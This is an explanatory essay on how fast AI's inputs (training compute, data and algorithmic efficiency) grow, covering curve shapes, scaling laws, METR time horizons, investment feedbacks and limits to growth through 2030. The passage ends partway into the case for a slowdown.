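# Exponential, faster or slower: the growth of AI's inputs and what feedbacks mean for extrapolating AI capability

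## Growth curves and the three inputs to AI progress

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) usually take something measurable, such as the computing power used to train a system or the system's score on a test, and extend its past trend. Their forecast for 2030 depends on the shape of the curve they extend. The computing power used to train the largest systems has grown several-fold every year for over a decade, and at least one measure of what the systems can do has also risen by a fairly steady percentage each year. Some researchers expect this steady growth to continue. Others expect it to slow as costs rise and supplies run short, and others expect it to speed up once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI.

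People sometimes ask whether AI progress is "exponential or convex", which mixes up two properties. A convex curve bends upward, so each year adds a larger absolute amount than the year before. Exponential growth, which is growth by a constant percentage per period, is always convex, but so are many slower kinds of growth. The upward bend, which is what most people notice on a chart, therefore does little to distinguish between forecasts. They differ on whether the percentage growth rate will stay constant, fall or rise.

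### Five curves a forecaster might fit

All five curves in this table start at 100 and reach 125 after one year.

| Curve | Formula (t in years) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Growth during year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 + 25t | 125 | 150 | 175 | 200 | 225 | 350 | 14% |
| Quadratic | 100 × (1 + 0.118t)² | 125 | 153 | 183 | 217 | 253 | 475 | 18% |
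| Exponential | 100 × 1.25^t | 125 | 156 | 195 | 244 | 305 | 931 | 25% |
| Hyperbolic | 100 / (1 − t/5) | 125 | 167 | 250 | 500 | infinite | none | 100% |
| Logistic (ceiling 300) | 300 / (1 + 2 × 0.7^t) | 125 | 152 | 178 | 203 | 225 | 284 | 14% |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so its percentage rate falls from the start. The quadratic curve, which grows with the square of time, is convex because it adds more each year, but *subexponential* because its percentage rate still falls. Its first doubling takes three and a half years and its second takes five. The exponential curve doubles every 3.1 years for as long as it lasts.

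In the hyperbolic curve, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the quantity itself. The first doubling takes 2.5 years, the next 1.25 and the next about 0.6. Because the doubling times keep halving, infinitely many doublings fit into five years. Hyperbolic growth is a form of *superexponential* growth, which is growth whose percentage rate rises over time, and its formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Nothing physical does that. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, notes that frictions typically lower the growth rate long before that date, leaving an S-shaped curve.

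The logistic curve is the standard S-curve. It looks exponential early on, passes an inflection point halfway to its ceiling (here just before the end of year two), and then levels off. Over the first five years it stays within about three units of the straight line. Someone with data from only those years could not tell whether the quantity was approaching a ceiling or would keep growing indefinitely.

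### What a logarithmic plot can show

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The slope of a curve on such a plot is its proportional growth rate, because the derivative of log x is (dx/dt)/x. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, subexponential growth as a curve that flattens as it climbs, and superexponential growth as a curve that steepens. In principle, three readings at equal intervals are enough to test for exponential growth, because the square of the middle reading should equal the product of the other two. For years 0, 2 and 4 of the exponential row, 156 squared equals 100 × 244, apart from rounding. In the hyperbolic row, the square is about 27,800 and the product is 50,000.

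Real data are noisy, which makes this test much weaker. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, fitted four curves to the computing power that went into notable AI models between 2010 and May 2024: a simple exponential, an exponential with a kink, one with a jump, and a hyperbolic curve. None of the alternatives robustly beat the simple exponential. But when Epoch resampled the data a thousand times, the kinked version came out ahead in 42 per cent of the resamples and the hyperbolic one in 24 per cent. Under the kinked fit, the interval for the latest growth rate ran from 3.9 to more than 100,000 times a year, presumably because the kink sometimes fell near the end of the series, leaving only a few points to determine the slope. The result also depended on which models were included. Among models that ranked in the top ten for compute at their release, a slowdown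 around 2018 beat the simple exponential in every resample.

Series on capability are much shorter. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, had fitted a straight line to the length of tasks that leading models could complete, plotted on a logarithmic scale, which implies exponential growth. The fit had an R² of 0.98. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to 15 of the models instead. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, before the series ended in November 2025, and its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

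That gap in error makes the logistic curve look better than it is. Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to minimise this same error on an ordinary scale, where the newest and largest readings dominate. METR fitted its line on a logarithmic scale, where a 10 per cent miss counts the same in 2019 as in 2025. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable and that data alone cannot rule out either curve. Their paper is better evidence of how little can be concluded from 15 data points than of a coming plateau.

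### Compute, data and algorithmic efficiency

Three inputs drive the progress that these curves describe. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Data* is the material the model learns from, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words) for language models. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, an older forum post, *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, cites an OpenAI analysis which found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute seven years later.

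The inputs overlap. Training on more tokens takes more operations, so measures of compute already reflect the quantity of data. The quality of data affects measured algorithmic efficiency, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of the gain usually credited to new algorithms comes from better data.

Forecasters often combine the inputs into one number, *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* defines it as the physical compute that a given level of performance would require if algorithms had not improved. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP, using methods four times as efficient as the base year's, has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

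The product of exponentials is also exponential, and its growth rate is the sum of theirs, since e^(at) × e^(bt) = e^((a+b)t). Genewein and colleagues split compute into two factors and estimate that hardware delivers 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, that investment in compute grows 2.5-fold, and that algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. Measured in doublings per year, the three rates are about 0.6, 1.3 and 1.6, which add up to 3.5. Annual percentages can't be added this way, since 50, 150 and 200 per cent sum to 400 per cent, while the true increase is 1,025 per cent. If investment stopped growing and the other two factors continued at the same rates, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, and a logarithmic plot would show a kink followed by a shallower straight line.

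Multiplying the estimates for the three inputs also multiplies their errors. For the decade from 2020 to 2030, *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* put algorithmic gains at 100 to 1,000 times, budgets at 1,000 to 10,000 times and hardware at 8 to 13 times. Together, these give a range of 800,000 to 130 million times. The two ends correspond to growth of 3.9 and 6.5 times a year, a seemingly small difference that compounds to a factor of 160 over ten years.

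Unlike a product, a sum of exponentials can grow at an increasing rate even when each part grows at a constant rate. Suppose an industry has 90 units of compute in an old line of work that grows 20 per cent a year and 10 units in a new line that triples every year. The total grows by 38 per cent in the first year, then by 59, 94, 134 and 166 per cent. On a logarithmic plot it steepens every year, as superexponential growth would, although neither line affects the other. The total speeds up because the fast line makes up more and more of it. In general, the growth rate of a sum is the average of the parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares. In continuous time, if each part keeps its own rate, that average rises at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the rates, which is positive unless all the parts grow at the same rate. The average can never pass the rate of the fastest part, here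 200 per cent, whereas the rate of hyperbolic growth has no such cap. An upward bend in a total, such as all the compute in use worldwide, is therefore weak evidence that AI progress is speeding itself up.

A product can also look exponential when none of its factors is. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially until the first inflection. Its growth rate then falls by each factor's share as that factor levels off, and reaches zero after the last one does. They treat the underlying language model and its later training in step-by-step reasoning as two such factors, and conclude that exponential growth will end unless new breakthroughs arrive. How worrying that is depends on how many factors there are. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that stack up.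 If so, any one of them leveling off would not slow growth much.

### What a scaling law does to exponential inputs

Ten times the compute does not make a model ten times better. Researchers describe the relation with a scaling law, a fitted formula that links a model's prediction error to its compute, size and training data. For a language model the error, or *loss*, measures how poorly it predicts the next token, and lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula:

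L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text itself is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by its finite training data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to be trained on less data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow in about equal proportion, each roughly as the square root of compute. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which used the same compute but had four times the parameters and less than a quarter of the training tokens.

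But their published coefficients were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the data points, which they recovered from a figure in the original paper. They found that the original optimiser had stopped too early and that rounding had distorted one exponent. Their corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

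With these numbers, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.974, of which 1.817 is the floor, 0.082 comes from limited size and 0.075 from limited data. With a hundred times the compute, spent on ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, the loss falls to 1.886. Another hundredfold increase brings it to 1.848. The first step lowered the loss by 0.088 and the second by 0.039, although the second used a hundred times as much compute. This is an example of diminishing returns, where each further unit of input lowers the loss by less than the one before.

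Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Here, every tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining gap above the floor. The gap therefore shrinks by a constant percentage each year only if compute grows exponentially. If compute grew linearly, each further reduction of a third would take longer than the last.

It is less certain that the formula holds far outside the fitted range. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 1,293 on their estimate of 2,085 for B. The original coefficients implied that the best use of compute was about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight curvature among their larger models, which they left for later work. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) treats their fitting procedure as still widely used and examines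 its "Rashomon effect", the statistician's name for several different models fitting the same data about equally well. This uncertainty remains even with data from hundreds of controlled training runs, a far better basis than forecasters have for most trends in AI.

### Choosing a measure of capability

To predict whether a model will be able to repair a piece of software, a forecaster needs a measure of capability, because a difference in loss, such as 1.89 instead of 1.97, doesn't show this. The choice of measure can determine the shape of the curve. The percentage of correct answers on a test is a poor measure of growth because it cannot exceed 100, so it must eventually flatten however fast the models improve.

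METR's answer is the *time horizon*: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of mostly software tasks, runs the AI models on the same tasks, and fits this equation for each model:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The coefficient β (unrelated to the exponent in the scaling law) sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With β at 1 and natural logarithms, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent of fifteen-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour ones. These times are for humans, and the model itself may take minutes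 to do an hour-long task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the method as a form of item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of questions together. The key idea is to measure ability on an outside scale, human time, though the horizon still depends on the set of tasks.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Genewein and colleagues call the general technique "benchmark stitching", in which a statistical model puts separate tests on one scale so that forecasters can compare systems across tests. Such an index has no natural zero, so a score of 150 does not mean 50 per cent more capability than a score of 100, and progress is best measured in points per year.

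Suppose a series of models gains 10 index points a year, and every 10 points happen to go with a doubling of the time horizon. After three years, the index has risen 30 points in a straight line, while the horizon has grown exponentially, from one hour to eight. On a fixed test of two-hour tasks (with β still at 1), the success rate has gone from 33 to 50 to 67 to 80 per cent, which is the middle of an S-curve. One person can call this progress linear and another exponential while agreeing on all the facts. Ability enters METR's equation as log h, and steady gains in log h are the same thing as exponential growth in h.

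If an index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, exponential growth in compute produces a straight line whose slope is proportional to compute's growth rate. If that growth rate halves, the index climbs half as fast but does not level off. A measure that rises in proportion to effective compute grows exponentially when compute does. Genewein and colleagues leave open both possibilities and everything between them. A change of pace carries over from one measure to another better than the shape of a curve does. If 10 index points still correspond to one doubling of the horizon, which needs to be checked, then a faster climb in the index means the horizon doubles in less time.

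### Positive and negative feedback

AI progress depends on growing inputs from outside, but it can also affect its own speed. *Positive feedback* is an effect of AI progress that speeds up further progress, and *negative feedback* is one that slows it down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example of each. More capable AI systems can do AI research themselves, which yields still more capable systems. But researchers make the easiest improvements to AI software first, so each advance makes the next one harder to find.

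One equation shows how the balance between them sets the curve:

dx/dt = k × x^(1+p)

The growth rate is k × x^p, where the exponent p (no longer a probability) measures how the level already reached, x, affects the growth rate. At p = 0 the growth rate is constant and the curve is exponential. Any positive p makes growth superexponential, and p = 1 gives the hyperbolic row of the table. Negative values make growth subexponential, with −1/2 giving the quadratic row and −1 the linear one. Positive feedbacks therefore produce superexponential growth only if they outweigh the negative ones. A straight line on a logarithmic plot may result from strong positive and negative feedbacks that cancel.

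Genewein and colleagues describe the two as racing against each other and warn that the difference between them is hard to measure early on. The equation supports this warning. With p = 0.1, growth is superexponential and x eventually reaches infinity, but x has to grow tenfold before its growth rate rises by a quarter. Epoch AI's estimate of training compute growth from only the 27 months up to May 2024 was imprecise, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year.

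## The view that compute and capability will keep growing exponentially

The compute used to train notable AI models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, a total increase of several hundred million times. The growth rate stayed much the same even as the leading developers changed from university groups to some of the world's largest companies, and the leading models from image classifiers to chatbots. The simplest forecast is that this rate will continue for a few more years.

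A forecast of continued exponential growth needs a reason as well as a past trend, because the growth lasts only as long as something keeps multiplying compute and capability. Plausibly, this happens because AI earns money that pays for more compute, and because developers put ever more effort into making their algorithms efficient.

### The record on training compute

The longest record comes from Epoch AI's study of 333 models released between 2010 and May 2024. Their training compute grew 4.1 times a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Two years earlier, Epoch AI had estimated about 4 times a year from a third as many models. Training compute grew faster among models that ranked in the top ten by compute at their release, at 5.3 times a year over the whole period. For language models, it grew 9.5 times a year after mid-2017, largely because they started small. After language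 models caught up with the biggest models of other kinds, around 2020, compute for the top ten language models grew about 5 times a year. Epoch AI summarises the overall growth as 4 to 5 times a year.

It is harder to tell whether that rate changed along the way. Epoch AI compared the simple exponential with its three rivals using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The table shows each rival's score minus the simple exponential's. A negative number favours the rival, and a gap of more than ten is by convention very strong evidence.

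| Curve | All notable models | Top ten by compute | Top ten without AlphaGo | Top ten language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential with a kink | +6 | −38 | −21 | −15 |
| Exponential with a jump | +9 | −44 | −19 | −16 |
| Hyperbolic | +3 | +37 | +39 | +19 |

A simple exponential fits the data on all notable models only slightly better than the alternatives. For the largest models, curves with a kink or a jump fit clearly better, because compute growth slowed around 2018, to about 4.2 times a year. That figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers recent growth to 3.3 times a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of four over six years.

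Epoch AI offers a tentative explanation for the slowdown. Before 2018, experiments were small compared with the hardware laboratories already had, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Runs above roughly 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took time to build.

Among the largest models, the hyperbolic curve did worse than the simple exponential in every resample. This is fairly good evidence against runaway growth in frontier compute before mid-2024. It has little bearing on what happens once AI systems do much of the research, since they did little of it in those years. The data therefore support constant exponential growth since about 2018 better than since 2010.

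Epoch AI also checked how well the trend would have predicted the training compute of later models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from there gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 4 to 8 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra that December. The two models are estimated to have used 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. This is a weak test because the growth rate came from data that included both models. Using only data from before GPT-3, the rate would have been 3.2 times a year for all notable models or 6.9 for the top ten, and the forecast for Gemini Ultra would have ranged from about 2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26.

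Grok 4 is a fairer test because xAI released it in July 2025, more than a year after the study's data ended. Its training run is the largest that Epoch AI knows of, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The same two lines from GPT-3 reach 4 × 10^26 and 11 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, so the trend held, though Grok 4 is near the bottom of the range.

### Chips, clusters and training runs in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, still estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020. Other measures of compute are also growing exponentially, but more slowly. The table combines data from that dashboard, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much compute the leading laboratories use, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and Epoch AI's series on data centres and chip production.

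| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× |
| All computing power that OpenAI uses | 2023–2025 | 4× |
| Computing power of the largest single data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3× |
| Computing power of all AI chips in existence | since 2022 | 3.3× |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× |

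Chip sales matter most for the long run. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock of chips will eventually grow at that rate too, because recent sales make up most of it. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's success, so growth has already slowed. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

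Data centre plans give some indication of how compute will grow over the next two years. In August 2024, the largest site had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The largest now, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million. Epoch AI expects the largest site by January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would pass 5 million by then. Since a site of this size takes about two years to build, most of what will be running in January 2028 should already be under construction. The known plans therefore suggest that growth will remain rapid but slow somewhat, though developers can also spread one training run across several sites.

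Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025, so the figure of 5 times a year rests mainly on older models. At least one important newer model, GPT-5, fell short of the trend set by its predecessors. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern.

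For the compute used in the largest training runs to have kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, some developer had to complete a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. The hardware for such a run exists. By March 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had about 690,000 H100-equivalents. Running at a third of their peak speed of 10^15 operations per second each, they would perform 2 × 10^27 operations in a hundred days. But a laboratory can instead use its chips for experiments, for serving customers or for several smaller runs. Outsiders don't know whether anyone used a site for one large run, so a slowdown in the largest runs of 2026 could go unnoticed for some time.

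### Where the growth in compute comes from

Training compute equals the money spent on a run multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and that AI chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Together, these imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the measured rate. Spending accounts for about three quarters of the doublings in compute. If spending stopped growing, training compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold.

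The 49 per cent rate is an average, and price-performance has improved unevenly. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as most new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The money buys bigger clusters and more time on them. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of chips in leading supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, and so did the speed of each chip, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Hardware utilisation, the share of peak speed that a run achieves, rose by a factor of 1.1 a year, though Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models. Together these account for growth of 2.8 times a year. Training compute grew 4.2 to 5 times a year, which leaves a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 for longer training runs. This remainder is rough because the figures come from different sets of models, but it fits the judgement in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*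 (2025) that bigger clusters have likely contributed most since 2018.

Longer training runs are the least durable part of the trend. If three-month runs lengthened by half every year, they would last about ten months after three years. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, developers could respond by adding hardware faster, but the computing power they use for training already grows at about the same rate as the world's stock of Nvidia chips. Without longer runs or a rising share of the world's chips, training compute would still grow exponentially, but by about 2.5 or 3 times a year instead of fivefold.

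### How AI pays for its own compute

The best argument that spending on AI will keep more than tripling every year is that AI revenue increasingly pays for it. More capable models bring in more revenue, which attracts capital to buy more compute, which in turn helps produce more capable models.

A simple equation shows when this loop produces steady growth. Let K be a developer's stock of compute, m the yearly revenue from each unit of it, q the price of a unit, and s the developer's spending on new compute as a share of revenue. Ignoring worn-out chips,

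dK/dt = (s × m / q) × K

The growth rate is s × m / q. It stays constant as long as each dollar's worth of compute keeps earning the same revenue and the developer keeps reinvesting the same share. Under these conditions, the positive feedback loop produces only exponential growth. This growth can continue despite some diminishing returns. When chip performance per dollar grows by 49 per cent a year, the price of a unit of compute falls by a third a year, so revenue per unit can fall at the same rate without slowing the growth of K. Growth would speed up if better models made each dollar of compute earn more, and slow down if the market filled up. A developer can also spend more than it earns, with s above one, for as long as investors cover the difference.

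Figures for 2025 and 2026 show each step of the feedback loop in operation. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning its current revenue scaled up to a full year, grew about tenfold in 2025. It then rose from 9 billion to 30 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026 and approached 45 billion by May. Much of the demand for frontier models came from coding and agentic work. Anthropic reportedly spent about 3 billion dollars on compute in the first quarter and was due to spend twice that in the second. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about 50 billion dollars, roughly triple its 2025 spending. Its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold over those two years, faster than its data centres' power draw, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

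The large cloud companies that build most of the data centres have raised their capital spending by a steadier 70 per cent a year, and total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching a trillion dollars a year. Spending growth of 1.7 times a year, multiplied by 1.49 for better chips, gives 2.5 times a year, which matches the growth in sales of computing power since 2024.

Rental prices also suggest that demand is real. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 per cent in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, even though the supply of chips was growing fast. If companies had been building data centres that nobody wanted to use, rents should have fallen.

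This doesn't show that the loop can keep running at its current speed. Epoch AI considers Anthropic's pace in early 2026 almost certainly unsustainable, since tripling every quarter means growing about 80-fold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have also grown faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of its chips, and that share can't grow indefinitely. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. From then on, part of the spending would depend on lenders, investors or savings, and therefore on expectations of future AI revenue.

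### Steady efficiency gains from growing effort

Algorithmic efficiency seems a less likely candidate for steady growth, because researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first. It can nevertheless grow at a constant rate if research effort grows fast enough. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work this out with an equation for the production of ideas that they take from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 work on growth:

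dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the research effort at a given moment, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. When λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, for example because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

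g_A = c × E^λ / A^β

More effort raises this rate, and past progress lowers it. The rate stays constant when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If effort grows at the rate g_E, the top grows at λ × g_E and the bottom at β × g_A. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = λ × g_E / β

Efficiency growth also tends to return to this rate after a disturbance. If efficiency grows faster, A^β outgrows E^λ and the growth rate falls. If it grows more slowly, the opposite happens. Near the steady rate, the gap shrinks at a rate of λ × g_E. With effort quadrupling every year and λ equal to 1, half of the gap disappears in about six months, which fits what Whitfill and colleagues say, that the adjustment takes months.

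Later work calls the ratio λ/β the *returns to research*, or r. In steady growth, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If r is 1, efficiency doubles each time input does, and if r is one half, input has to double twice for efficiency to double once.

With constant effort, c × E^λ is a fixed number, k, and the equation becomes dA/dt = k × A^(1−β). Moving the powers of A to one side and integrating gives

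A = (A₀^β + β × k × t)^(1/β)

where A₀ is the starting level. After enough time, A grows in proportion to t^(1/β). This is the feedback equation from the previous section, with p equal to −β. With β at 2, for example, efficiency grows only as the square root of time. For any positive β, the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

The difference soon becomes large. If λ and β both equal 1, and two laboratories' efficiency starts out growing at the same rate, the results depend on how their research effort changes. One laboratory doubles its effort every year, and its efficiency also doubles every year, reaching 1,024 times the starting level after ten years. The other keeps its effort constant and reaches about 8 times the starting level. Its researchers add the same amount of efficiency each year, but that amount is a shrinking percentage of the total.

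Steady exponential progress in algorithms therefore depends on exponentially growing effort. Efficiency can follow a straight line on a logarithmic plot even as ideas get harder to find, if developers add effort fast enough to make up for the difficulty.

How long this can last depends partly on what counts as effort. Whitfill and colleagues measure it by experimental compute alone, assuming that compute limits progress more than researchers' time does. By that measure, effort has grown very fast, since OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If people matter too, the growth of effort is a weighted average of compute growth and labour growth, and human labour cannot quadruple every year for long. In both cases, efficiency gains depend partly on the investment loop, so a forecaster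 shouldn't count on them to make up for a slowdown in compute.

### From growing compute to growing capability

Whitfill and colleagues use the same equation to connect compute to METR's time horizon. They treat the horizon, Y, as a function of effective compute, C × A, where C is training compute. If that function is a power law with exponent γ, then

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

If training compute and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, g, then g_A is (λ/β) × g and the whole expression becomes

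g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The horizon then grows exponentially whenever compute does, at a proportional rate, even with diminishing returns. For example, if compute and efficiency both triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold, and a horizon that rises only as the square root of effective compute still triples every year. Historical rates are close to this example. METR's horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues found that, for OpenAI's models, total research and training compute grew at nearly the same rate as the horizon.

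Two trends that rise together don't prove that one causes the other, so a more direct test compared models within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ greatly in training compute but hardly at all in algorithms. If the power law is right, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope in each family. Once each combination of family and benchmark was given its own starting level, a single shared slope explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation, or 95 per cent after correcting for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data.

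The relation held over about four orders of magnitude, but the line flattened somewhat at the top, and the correction did not remove all of the bend. The flattening matters because a forecast extends the line from that end. Most of the horizons were also inferred from benchmark scores. Whitfill and colleagues call the result broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive.

In their theory, if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon. A forecaster who extends the horizon's trend to 2030 therefore assumes that compute will keep growing at the same rate, or that something else will make up for the slowdown.

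Many extrapolations leave that condition out. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) fit exponential curves to a range of AI measures and assume that the time horizon will keep doubling every seven months. They conclude that AI in 2030 will be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5. In their calculation, the length of software tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time grows 5,000-fold from GPT-4 to 2030. On an index that rises by a fixed number of points for each doubling, the same progress would be about twelve equal steps. They add that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

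### Whether the inputs can keep growing until 2030

The most authoritative support for extending the trend in inputs is the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Over 100 experts helped produce it, including nominees from more than 30 countries. Bengio, Clare and colleagues judge that exponential growth in compute, algorithmic techniques and data is technically feasible until around 2030. On compute, they cite analyses which found that frontier models could keep growing at current rates without reaching fundamental limits on chip manufacturing or energy. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of 2 to 6 each year, and report that experts disagree about how long this can last.

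They say that supplies of energy, chips and data leave room for the largest training runs to grow 125-fold by 2030, and that training compute would grow about 3,000-fold by then if the current trend continued. The second figure is 24 times the first. At five times a year, 125-fold growth takes three years and 3,000-fold growth takes about five. Spread over the four years from 2026 to 2030, 125-fold growth is only 3.3 times a year. Someone could therefore accept the 125-fold figure and still expect compute to grow more slowly than it has since 2020.

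A claim that something is technically feasible is also much weaker than a forecast that it will happen. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will stall, slow down, continue or accelerate, and they find little agreement among experts on which is most likely. In the scenario where progress continues, AI systems in 2030 complete many digital tasks that would take a person a month. The historical comparison for this scenario is Moore's law, under which computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades.

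Their main caveat about the inputs is that AI revenue may not cover the cost of training, because many businesses struggle to adopt AI and consumers' trust in it is low. A frontier training run already costs about 500 million dollars, and they expect the next generation to cost between 1 and 10 billion. If revenue falls short, companies may cut investment sharply, which would slow the fivefold growth in training compute. If revenue is sufficient and costs keep growing 3.5 times a year, a frontier run would cost 75 billion dollars after four years.

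## The view that growth will slow as costs rise and limits are reached

If training costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a frontier run that costs about 500 million dollars today would cost about 900 billion in six years. That is close to what the world now spends on AI chips and data centres in a year. People who expect a slowdown argue that AI has improved steadily since 2020 because developers increased its inputs exponentially, and that progress will slow when growth in those inputs slows.

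People disagree about whether money, construction time, electricity or chips will run short first. The newer ways of using compute may also bring weaker returns. In 2026, some developers slowed down on purpose.

### Equal steps for ever larger sums

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the case in a series of essays and restated its main points in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). He observes that every known way of adding compute produces steady gains only while the compute itself grows exponentially. In the simplest version, a model's score S rises with the logarithm of compute C:

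S = a + b × log₁₀ C

Every tenfold increase in compute then adds the same b points. If the latest gain of b points took a $500 million training run, the next three would take runs costing $5 billion, $50 billion and $500 billion on the same hardware.

Better hardware lowers these bills, but slowly. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, a developer with a fixed budget has to wait almost six years for ten times the compute. When compute grows fivefold a year, the same increase takes 17 months. If spending stopped growing, gains from compute would come about a quarter as fast.

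Ord also notes that on the best-known scaling graphs, halving a language model's loss takes about a million times as much compute (20 doublings). The figure is so large partly because it covers the whole loss, including the part no model can remove. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected formula, halving only the removable part takes about 50 times the compute.

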